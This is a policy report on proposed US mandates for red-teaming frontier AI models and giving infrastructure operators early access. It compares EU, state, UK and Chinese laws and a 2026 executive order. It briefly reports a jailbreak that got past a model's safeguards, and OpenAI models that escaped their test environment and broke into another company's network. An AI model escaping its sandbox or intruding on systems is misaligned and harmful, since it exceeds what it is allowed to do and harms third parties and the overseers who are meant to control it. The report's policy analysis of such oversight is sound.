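# Mandatory red-teaming of frontier AI models and early access for critical-infrastructure operators

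## What would these mandates require, and why now?

Some legislators want to impose two legal duties on companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Mandatory red-teaming would require a developer to test a new model adversarially before release, above all for its ability to break into computer systems, and report the results. Mandatory early access would let the organisations that run power grids, banks, hospitals and water systems use the model, or see what it had found, before the public could. Several bills in the United States Congress include some version of one or both duties. None had become law by late November 2026, according to *United States*, the lawyer Jonathan Tam's overview of American rules on AI safety. The federal government does have a voluntary scheme, which President Trump set up in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting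 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* defines a frontier model, roughly, as one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models of its time. That is too loose for a statute, and drafters draw the line in different places. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would cover any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind that draft takes into account the company's size as well as the model's.

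Red-teaming comes from computer security, where a red team attacks an organisation's own systems to find their weaknesses. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI red-teaming is a branch of this older practice, although its practitioners have mostly worked apart from it. Red-teaming a frontier model can mean two different things. Testers may have the model try to break into software in a sealed environment, or they may attack the model's safeguards, which are the refusal training, automated filters, monitoring and account checks that developers use to try to stop users from getting harmful help. A技technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak. Sinha and colleagues observe that a small code change usually fixes an ordinary software flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. If a red team gets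 past the safeguards, the developer may therefore be unable to repair them and have to decide instead who should have access to the model.

The flaws that matter to infrastructure are mostly ordinary software flaws. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended, an exploit is a working method of using that mistake, and a patch is the corrected code that fixes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the makers don't know about, so no patch exists. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It allowed anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD to crash that machine. Even after a patch is released, every machine stays open to attack until someone installs it, and the patch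 itself gives attackers a hint about where to look.

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm security, the economy or public health: energy, water, finance, health care and communications. An operator is an organisation that runs such a system, while vendors supply its software and equipment. A water utility can install a patch or disconnect a vulnerable pump controller, but it usually has to wait for the vendor to correct the code. Warner's bill would open testing to both operators and the companies that build or maintain their systems.

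### The case for letting defenders go first

A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both a hospital's security staff and a gang trying to extort the hospital. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic report that the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that these gains made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. If they are right, a developer cannot easily remove the offensive skill and keep the defensive one.

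One of their experiments illustrates how fast the balance between attack and defense can shift. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had since patched them. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn these into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Only a month before, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, an advantage for defenders that disappeared with the next model.

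General release gives attackers and defenders such a tool on the same day, but defenders need more time to use it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works against one target, while a defender has to run the model, check that its findings are real, decide which matter most and then patch every affected machine. Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, listed these steps at a panel discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), and said that many organisations cannot carry them out. Anthropic reported that when it announced Mythos Preview, after some weeks of searching, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

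Most models do not justify a delayed release, so testing is meant to identify the ones that do. Through red-teaming, a developer or government can learn whether a particular model is strong enough that releasing it to everyone at once would favour attackers. If it is, early access lets a limited group of defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before anyone else has it.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, citing the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The researchers are less sure about the short run and concede that attackers could gain if developers release such models carelessly. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, since it sells the model and chose its first users. The precedent is also a weak guide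 to the transition. A skilled person must still turn a fuzzer's crash into an attack, whereas Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

The head start also helps only until rivals catch up. At the Broadband Breakfast panel, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, guessed that China was three to six months behind. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, thought that 30 days might be enough to identify some of the worst problems but not to build up a defence against them. Both are personal judgements. If patching takes longer than rivals need to catch up, early access reduces the exposure without ending it.

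Apart from timing, another reason to give defenders special access is that safeguards respond to what a user asks for, and a defender who wants a piece of malicious code explained can look a lot like an attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's network. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), that the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models' refusals got in the way. Access may therefore be worth little to defenders unless the developer also loosens the safeguards.

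### Two duties, separable in law

A duty to test and report requires developers to give the government or the public information about their models. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. A developer could meet all of these requirements without giving any hospital access to its models.

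A duty to share would require developers to give operators either the model itself or only its findings, so that operators can fix flaws in their systems. The difference is large for a small utility, because using the model takes skilled staff, while installing a patch that someone else has already checked takes far fewer. Sharing only the findings also means the developer need not release the model. The June order provides for both options on a voluntary basis, with help for operators in getting access to models and a clearinghouse that validates flaws and distributes patches.

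Warner's bill connects the two duties only loosely. At least 21 days before release, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and defends national security systems, access to the model, including its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The NSA, not the developer, would then let operators into a secure test-bed where they could find out what the model might do to their systems. The access provision does not require the developer to test anything itself. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the developer also does not have to wait for the NSA to finish testing before releasing the model.

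### Five degrees of compulsion

Accounts of the subject often blur how much force a given scheme has. Broadband Breakfast wrote that the June order "requires" a 30-day government review, when the order offers developers a voluntary framework with up to 30 days of government access. Five degrees are worth keeping apart:

1. Voluntary agreement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, reviews some models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*.
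2. Informal pressure. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners of which the government approved, a source told the reporters of Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026); OpenAI confirmed the next day, as AP (2026) reported, that it was restricting the release at the administration's request.
3. A duty to test. A proposed framework, the subject of comments in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release but would not let CAISI block the release.
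4. A duty to give access. Warner's bill would fine a developer at least $100,000 a day for releasing a frontier model without first opening it to the NSA.
5. A duty to obtain approval before release. The nearest American example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Under it a developer could generally deploy a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

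The list is ordered by legal force, which can differ from practical force. Under the framework in the third example, the developer may release the model after a deadline even if CAISI has not finished. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the requirement therefore binds only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill similarly allows release if the government's review runs late. By contrast, a request alone was enough to hold back GPT-5.6. Two weeks before making it, the administration had used an export-control power against two Anthropic models, leaving the company no practical choice but to switch them off for every user worldwide.

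A power to stop a release also differs from a duty to obtain approval. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to halt it. The department could seek a halt only if it foresaw a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Under an approval rule, the developer would have to wait for permission even if the danger turned out to be slight.

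### What made it urgent in 2026

An earlier bill in Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks, imposed red-teaming standards on developers and banned the deployment of risky models. The bill, which dates from December 2024 and is now defunct, is listed in the legislation database AGORA.

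The idea of these mandates revived on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Instead of releasing the model generally, it gave access to about fifty organisations, most of them makers or maintainers of important software. OpenAI was preparing a similarly restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Private companies were now deciding which defenders would see a new kind of tool first, and the speakers at the Broadband Breakfast panel in June broadly agreed that a national security problem should not be handled this way.

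The administration responded with the June order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order lets developers and the government jointly choose which "trusted partners" get a model early, and these could include critical-infrastructure companies. Developers were also releasing models faster. One tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A full 30-day review would take up more than half of the 49-day gap.

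Warner's bill followed in July and the Gottheimer–Lawler bill in November, a week after elections that gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect the new majority to take up AI policy but say its plans were still unclear at the start of December.

Opponents and sceptics of a mandate raise three main objections. The first is the burden of testing, weeks of delay and the staff that operators would need. The second is confidentiality, because more people would have access to model weights and lists of unpatched flaws. The third is the difficulty of deciding which models a law should cover and which of the many thousands of utilities, banks and hospitals should get early access.

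## What testing do existing laws already require?

Four laws in Europe and the United States impose safety duties on developers of frontier models. Only the European Union's AI Act expressly requires developers to attack their own models and document the results. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and summarise the findings of their risk assessments. None of the four laws requires developers to give infrastructure operators access to a model before or after its release.

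The European law requires developers to red-team their models, while the American laws require it only if a developer's own plan includes it.

| Law | Covers | Testing | Who sees the results | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
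| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million | Whatever the developer's own plan provides | The public, in summary; the state's Office of Emergency Services for risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The public, in summary; a new office in the Department of Financial Services for risks from internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
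| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | The public, in summary; the state's emergency management agency and attorney general for audits | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; audits and most other duties from 1 January 2028 |

The operations in the second column are the individual calculations that computers perform in training a model, a rough measure of its scale.

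### The American reporting duty that lapsed

For a little over a year, the United States required some AI developers to report red-team results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government how those models performed in red-team tests. Until the government had written guidance on testing, they had to report any results they already had on a few named dangers, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits, so a company that had run no tests had nothing to report.

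In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this a quarterly reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

Most state bills still take their computing threshold from the Biden order, though it is no longer in force, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Trump administration's June 2026 order sets no computing threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the June order lets the director of the NSA choose which models are covered.

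### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The article does not specify which attacks to try, how long testers should have, or what score would make a model too dangerous to release. It also does not require outside testers, and CSIS reads the Act as allowing a developer to evaluate the model itself.

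The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance some other way. The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, including cyber offence, which covers help with finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits as well as attacks on critical infrastructure. Signatories describe their evaluations in a report to the AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market.

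The code also goes further than the Act on who does the testing. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless, according to CSIS, the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Industry complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement exceeded the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for similar models weakens this safeguard, because the developer will usually rely on its own tests to show the similarity. The leap in exploit-writing from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview suggests that similarity to an earlier model is a poor guide to hacking skill unless someone has tested for that skill.

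Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand a developer's documents, including those describing its adversarial testing, and can evaluate the model. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

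The possible fines are much larger than the American ones. A fine of 3% would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, while California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

### American laws and the developer's own plan

California's law, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each large developer to write and publish a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it assesses whether a model has reached that point, and what safeguards it then applies. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the protection of unreleased weights. The law does not prescribe any test, and nothing in it clearly rules out a poor framework that promises only a written quiz on hacking.

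Once the company has published its framework, the state attorney general can sue if the company breaks the promises in it. The company can change those promises, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a material change.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact information that would endanger trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a hospital's security team may learn what the developer found only on the day everyone else gets the model.

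The weakest point for infrastructure is how SB 53 defines the risks that a developer must assess. The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the definition covers a model that gives expert-level help, but for cyberattacks the model must be acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who has a model write an exploit and then directs the attack on a water utility himself seems to fall outside that wording. The European code covers this use, which is the one that worried people about Claude Mythos Preview. Developers may well test for it anyway, and must do so if their frameworks say they will, but California's definition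 does not require it.

New York's law ended up nearly the same as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature. These replaced much of the original text with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). New York adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk unchanged, including its gap for human-directed attacks.

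The New York law, as published by the State Senate, still differs from California's in some ways. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, charge large developers for its costs and write rules, which may include further reporting requirements. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statute requires this statement to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not test results, although the office can ask for more.

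### Illinois and the argument over outside checks

State legislators have repeatedly tried to require outside checks on AI developers. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a 2025 version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final text left out the audits. New York's bill also originally required outside evaluation, but CSIS reports that legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. An earlier and much stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined included that shutdown requirement.

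Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 after the state House passed it unanimously with OpenAI's endorsement. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York.

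According to the National Law Review summary, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the Act and on how good its internal controls are. This is narrower than the red-teaming that readers might infer from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which refers to safety audits "of frontier AI models". An auditor could therefore establish that a developer ran the cyber tests promised in its framework without finding out how well the model hacks. If the promised tests were weak, the developer could run them and still get a clean audit.

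The public will get a summary of the findings and a redacted report. The summary cited above says the emergency management agency and the attorney general also get the redacted report, but National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says they get the full one. The difference matters because the specifics of a cyber evaluation are among the details a developer is most likely to redact.

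### California's first year

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026), but its first year has produced little public evidence about how well companies comply. The Office of Emergency Services' first summary of reported incidents and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027.

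On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq. It is harder to judge how much testing supports such documents. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of the seven companies it graded reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. That finding dates from before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring the law's results.

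*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, is the fullest review so far. A team under Scott Singer wrote it as a guide to putting the law into practice. It treats some basic questions as still open in November 2026, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also says that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

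The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI models shows why that last point is pressing. SB 53's list of reportable incidents covers stolen weights and loss of control, but only where someone dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, a term with high thresholds, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion could fall outside all of these, depending on how the models behaved towards OpenAI's monitoring.

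Carnegie's title comes from the approach the study attributes to the law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy brief, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions for enforcement. The statute supports this objection, since it gives officials incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and the right to sue, but no inspectors and no power to test a model. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nonetheless considers mandated transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against writing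 particular red-team exercises into a statute, but a weaker one against letting someone outside the company check that the exercises took place.

### Britain and China

British law does not require developers to test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government's testing body, examines models before release when developers give it access, but it cannot block a release. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill.

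At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea got leading AI companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks and assess the risks of their models. CSIS cites an outside tracker that has since graded the companies on how well they have kept these promises. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. The grades are one group's judgement, but they help explain why legislators wanted these promises written into law.

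China requires testing before release, mainly of what a model says. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The accompanying national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. Another bank of at least 500 questions tests whether the model refuses what it should. None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to break into computers, so a developer could pass the assessment without anyone having measured what its model can do to a power grid. The 2023 rules also do not cover models that developers keep for internal use.

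### Access for operators

No law described here gives a power company, bank, hospital or water utility the right to use a frontier model before its public release, or to see the flaws that the model has found. The European rules treat critical infrastructure as something that could be harmed. Signatories to the code must report a serious disruption of it to the AI Office within two days.

The closest European provision requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build their own AI systems on those models. A hospital group building such a system would be entitled to the documents, which explain the model's capabilities and limits. They would not list unpatched flaws in the hospital's equipment.

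New York's law places its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office may share incident reports with other government bodies, and its rules may cover how information is shared after an incident. The New York State Senate text does not authorize the office to order early access for a bank, and it exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. California has a similar exemption.

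The state laws could even complicate voluntary early access. In California and New York, a developer must publish a risk summary by the time it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Sharing it mainly for evaluation does not count. A utility that runs the model against its own control software to find and fix flaws is arguably using it. If so, the developer would have to publish the summary by the day the first utility got access, perhaps weeks before general release.

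## Is the 2026 US pre-release framework voluntary in practice?

No law in force gives operators early access to models, but President Trump's June 2026 order sets up a way for them to get it. Developers have no legal duty to take part, but it is much less clear that leading developers can refuse in practice. Within four weeks of the signing, the government had forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline and had persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch.

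### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask before it knows whether the order covers its model.

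The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the text the White House issued, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, and help choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. One stated purpose of partner access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Separately, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and operators defend themselves, must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

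The order's section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and the order's general provisions expressly preserve the powers agencies hold under other laws. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reads the disclaimer more broadly, as ruling out the "FDA for AI" that people in Washington had been discussing, an agency that would approve models as the FDA approves medicines. The general provisions also say that nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not use the disclaimer as grounds to sue.

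### Thirty days before what?

News reports often misstate when the government gets access. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), for instance, describes companies submitting models up to 30 days before public release. In the order, the 30 days come before the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners", who get the model after the government but before the public.

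The order does not guarantee hospitals or other critical-infrastructure operators any time with a model before criminals can use it. A developer could give the government access for 30 days and a power company access for one day, then release the model publicly the next morning, and still follow the order. It could also give its partners three months. The government's access is limited to 30 days and has no minimum length. Partner access is added to that period, so the wait before a public launch can be longer than 30 days.

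An earlier draft of the order set the review at 90 days. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but scrapped the ceremony over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", The Next Web reported. It is unclear whether the review would have been compulsory, because The Next Web called it mandatory while Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) described a voluntary review that shrank from 90 days to 30. Operators would have gained from the extra 60 days only if the government had shared its testers' findings with them.

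### A framework that few people have read

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. According to Fortune (2026), White House staff went through the final version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August, and the companies present agreed to it.

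The public has not seen the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read the details. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unreleased, as did Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October. No news of its publication seems to have appeared by early December.

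Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the August meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the release version. This makes the test results more relevant to the released product but leaves the developer less time to fix problems the testers find.

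Axios' sources also said that the framework excludes open models, which is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it, so a review can change what attackers get only if it happens before release. In July the Congressional Research Service had warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials drew the criteria narrowly or if the review was too short to find the risks. If the sources are right, the exclusion of open models already makes the criteria narrow in one important respect.

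Secrecy also weakens the claim that the scheme is voluntary. As Semafor pointed out on the day of the briefing, a company that did not attend has to decide whether to join an arrangement whose terms it has not read. Many firms with less advanced models will probably never face that choice, since Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude them. Operators face similar uncertainty because the administration has not published a list of trusted partners, and a water utility that wanted to become one would not know what it had to show.

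### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had welcomed the order as "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", according to Newsday. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter directing it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, and Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic's own foreign employees.

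Anthropic wrote that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the safeguards in question were meant to limit Fable 5's use for certain security tasks, including finding software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic considered the problem narrow.

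The letter covered only foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers within hours, leaving its older models running. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A bank or utility that had built Fable 5 into its security work would have lost access that evening, as would any criminals using the model.

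On 26 June the department allowed a defined set of trusted partners to regain access to Mythos 5. The executive order also uses the phrase "trusted partners", but the framework for choosing them did not yet exist. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The terms of the settlement are only partly public. The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could learn little from that wording about what standard Fable 5 had failed to meet, or how it later met it.

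On 26 June, before Anthropic's models were fully available again, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In a public remark quoted by the intelligence firm Stratfor, OpenAI said it did not think this kind of government access process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

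Both episodes happened before officials finished the framework in August, so neither tested it. The letter about Fable 5 recalled a model that was already on sale. The government did delay the release of GPT-5.6, but through a request for which it had published no procedure. The cases are evidence of what the government can do outside the framework, and any developer would consider that when deciding whether to join.

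### The powers behind a request

A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, found no law that would let a president force developers to submit their models for vetting. Dean Ball is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas.

The nearest candidate was the Defense Production Act, the statute behind President Biden's lapsed reporting duty. They went through its three main parts:

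- Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets him encourage the production of critical materials with grants and loan guarantees.
- Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by inspecting their books, records and property.

Ball and Frazier argue that the forced disclosure of a model fits none of these well. Title VII comes closest, but they read it as a collection of supporting powers, used mostly to find weak points in supply chains. Biden's order had asked for test results, a smaller demand than the model itself. A government lawyer could reply that a model stored on a company's servers is property open to inspection. Ball and Frazier call their review preliminary. They more quickly dismiss the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings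 with foreign parties during a declared emergency, and the Communications Act of 1934. They think either would need a stretched reading that courts would probably reject.

They proposed a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks instead. CAISI would run publicly disclosed evaluations and warn CISA if a model threatened infrastructure. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was imminent, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help operators look for flaws and intruders. The June order also established a short voluntary review, but it made the benchmark secret and gave the key decision to the NSA.

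Their article does not discuss export controls, which the government used five weeks later. Export law restricts sending sensitive technology abroad. It also treats releasing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which explains how the directive could reach Anthropic's own staff. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

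Export controls are a clumsy tool for vetting models. They are aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality might have kept serving many of them. An export control also does not require a company to submit a model for testing or to let a hospital use it early. But even if the government lacks the authority to demand a test, it may be able to get one, because officials can offer to lift a control in return for commitments they had no power to order. The Next Web describes the June settlement as roughly this kind of exchange.

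In a letter of 4 August to six senior officials, including Lutnick, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model or face an export control, and how they record such demands. They also asked how a company could contest a restriction, how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release, and how the administration would avoid cutting off infrastructure operators. The letter, which Senator Mark Warner's office published, requested an answer within 30 days.

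The senators accept that the government may have had real security concerns in June. They object that nobody outside the government could predict what it would do, and they want Congress to write the rules into a statute. They also argue that unpredictable restrictions will push customers towards Chinese models, and cite a Chinese AI company whose share price roughly doubled after the Fable 5 suspension. The share price is weak evidence, because investors may have expected customers to switch who never did. The worry is more plausible for infrastructure operators, who have good reason to avoid a security tool that could suddenly become unavailable.

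### Licensing in all but name?

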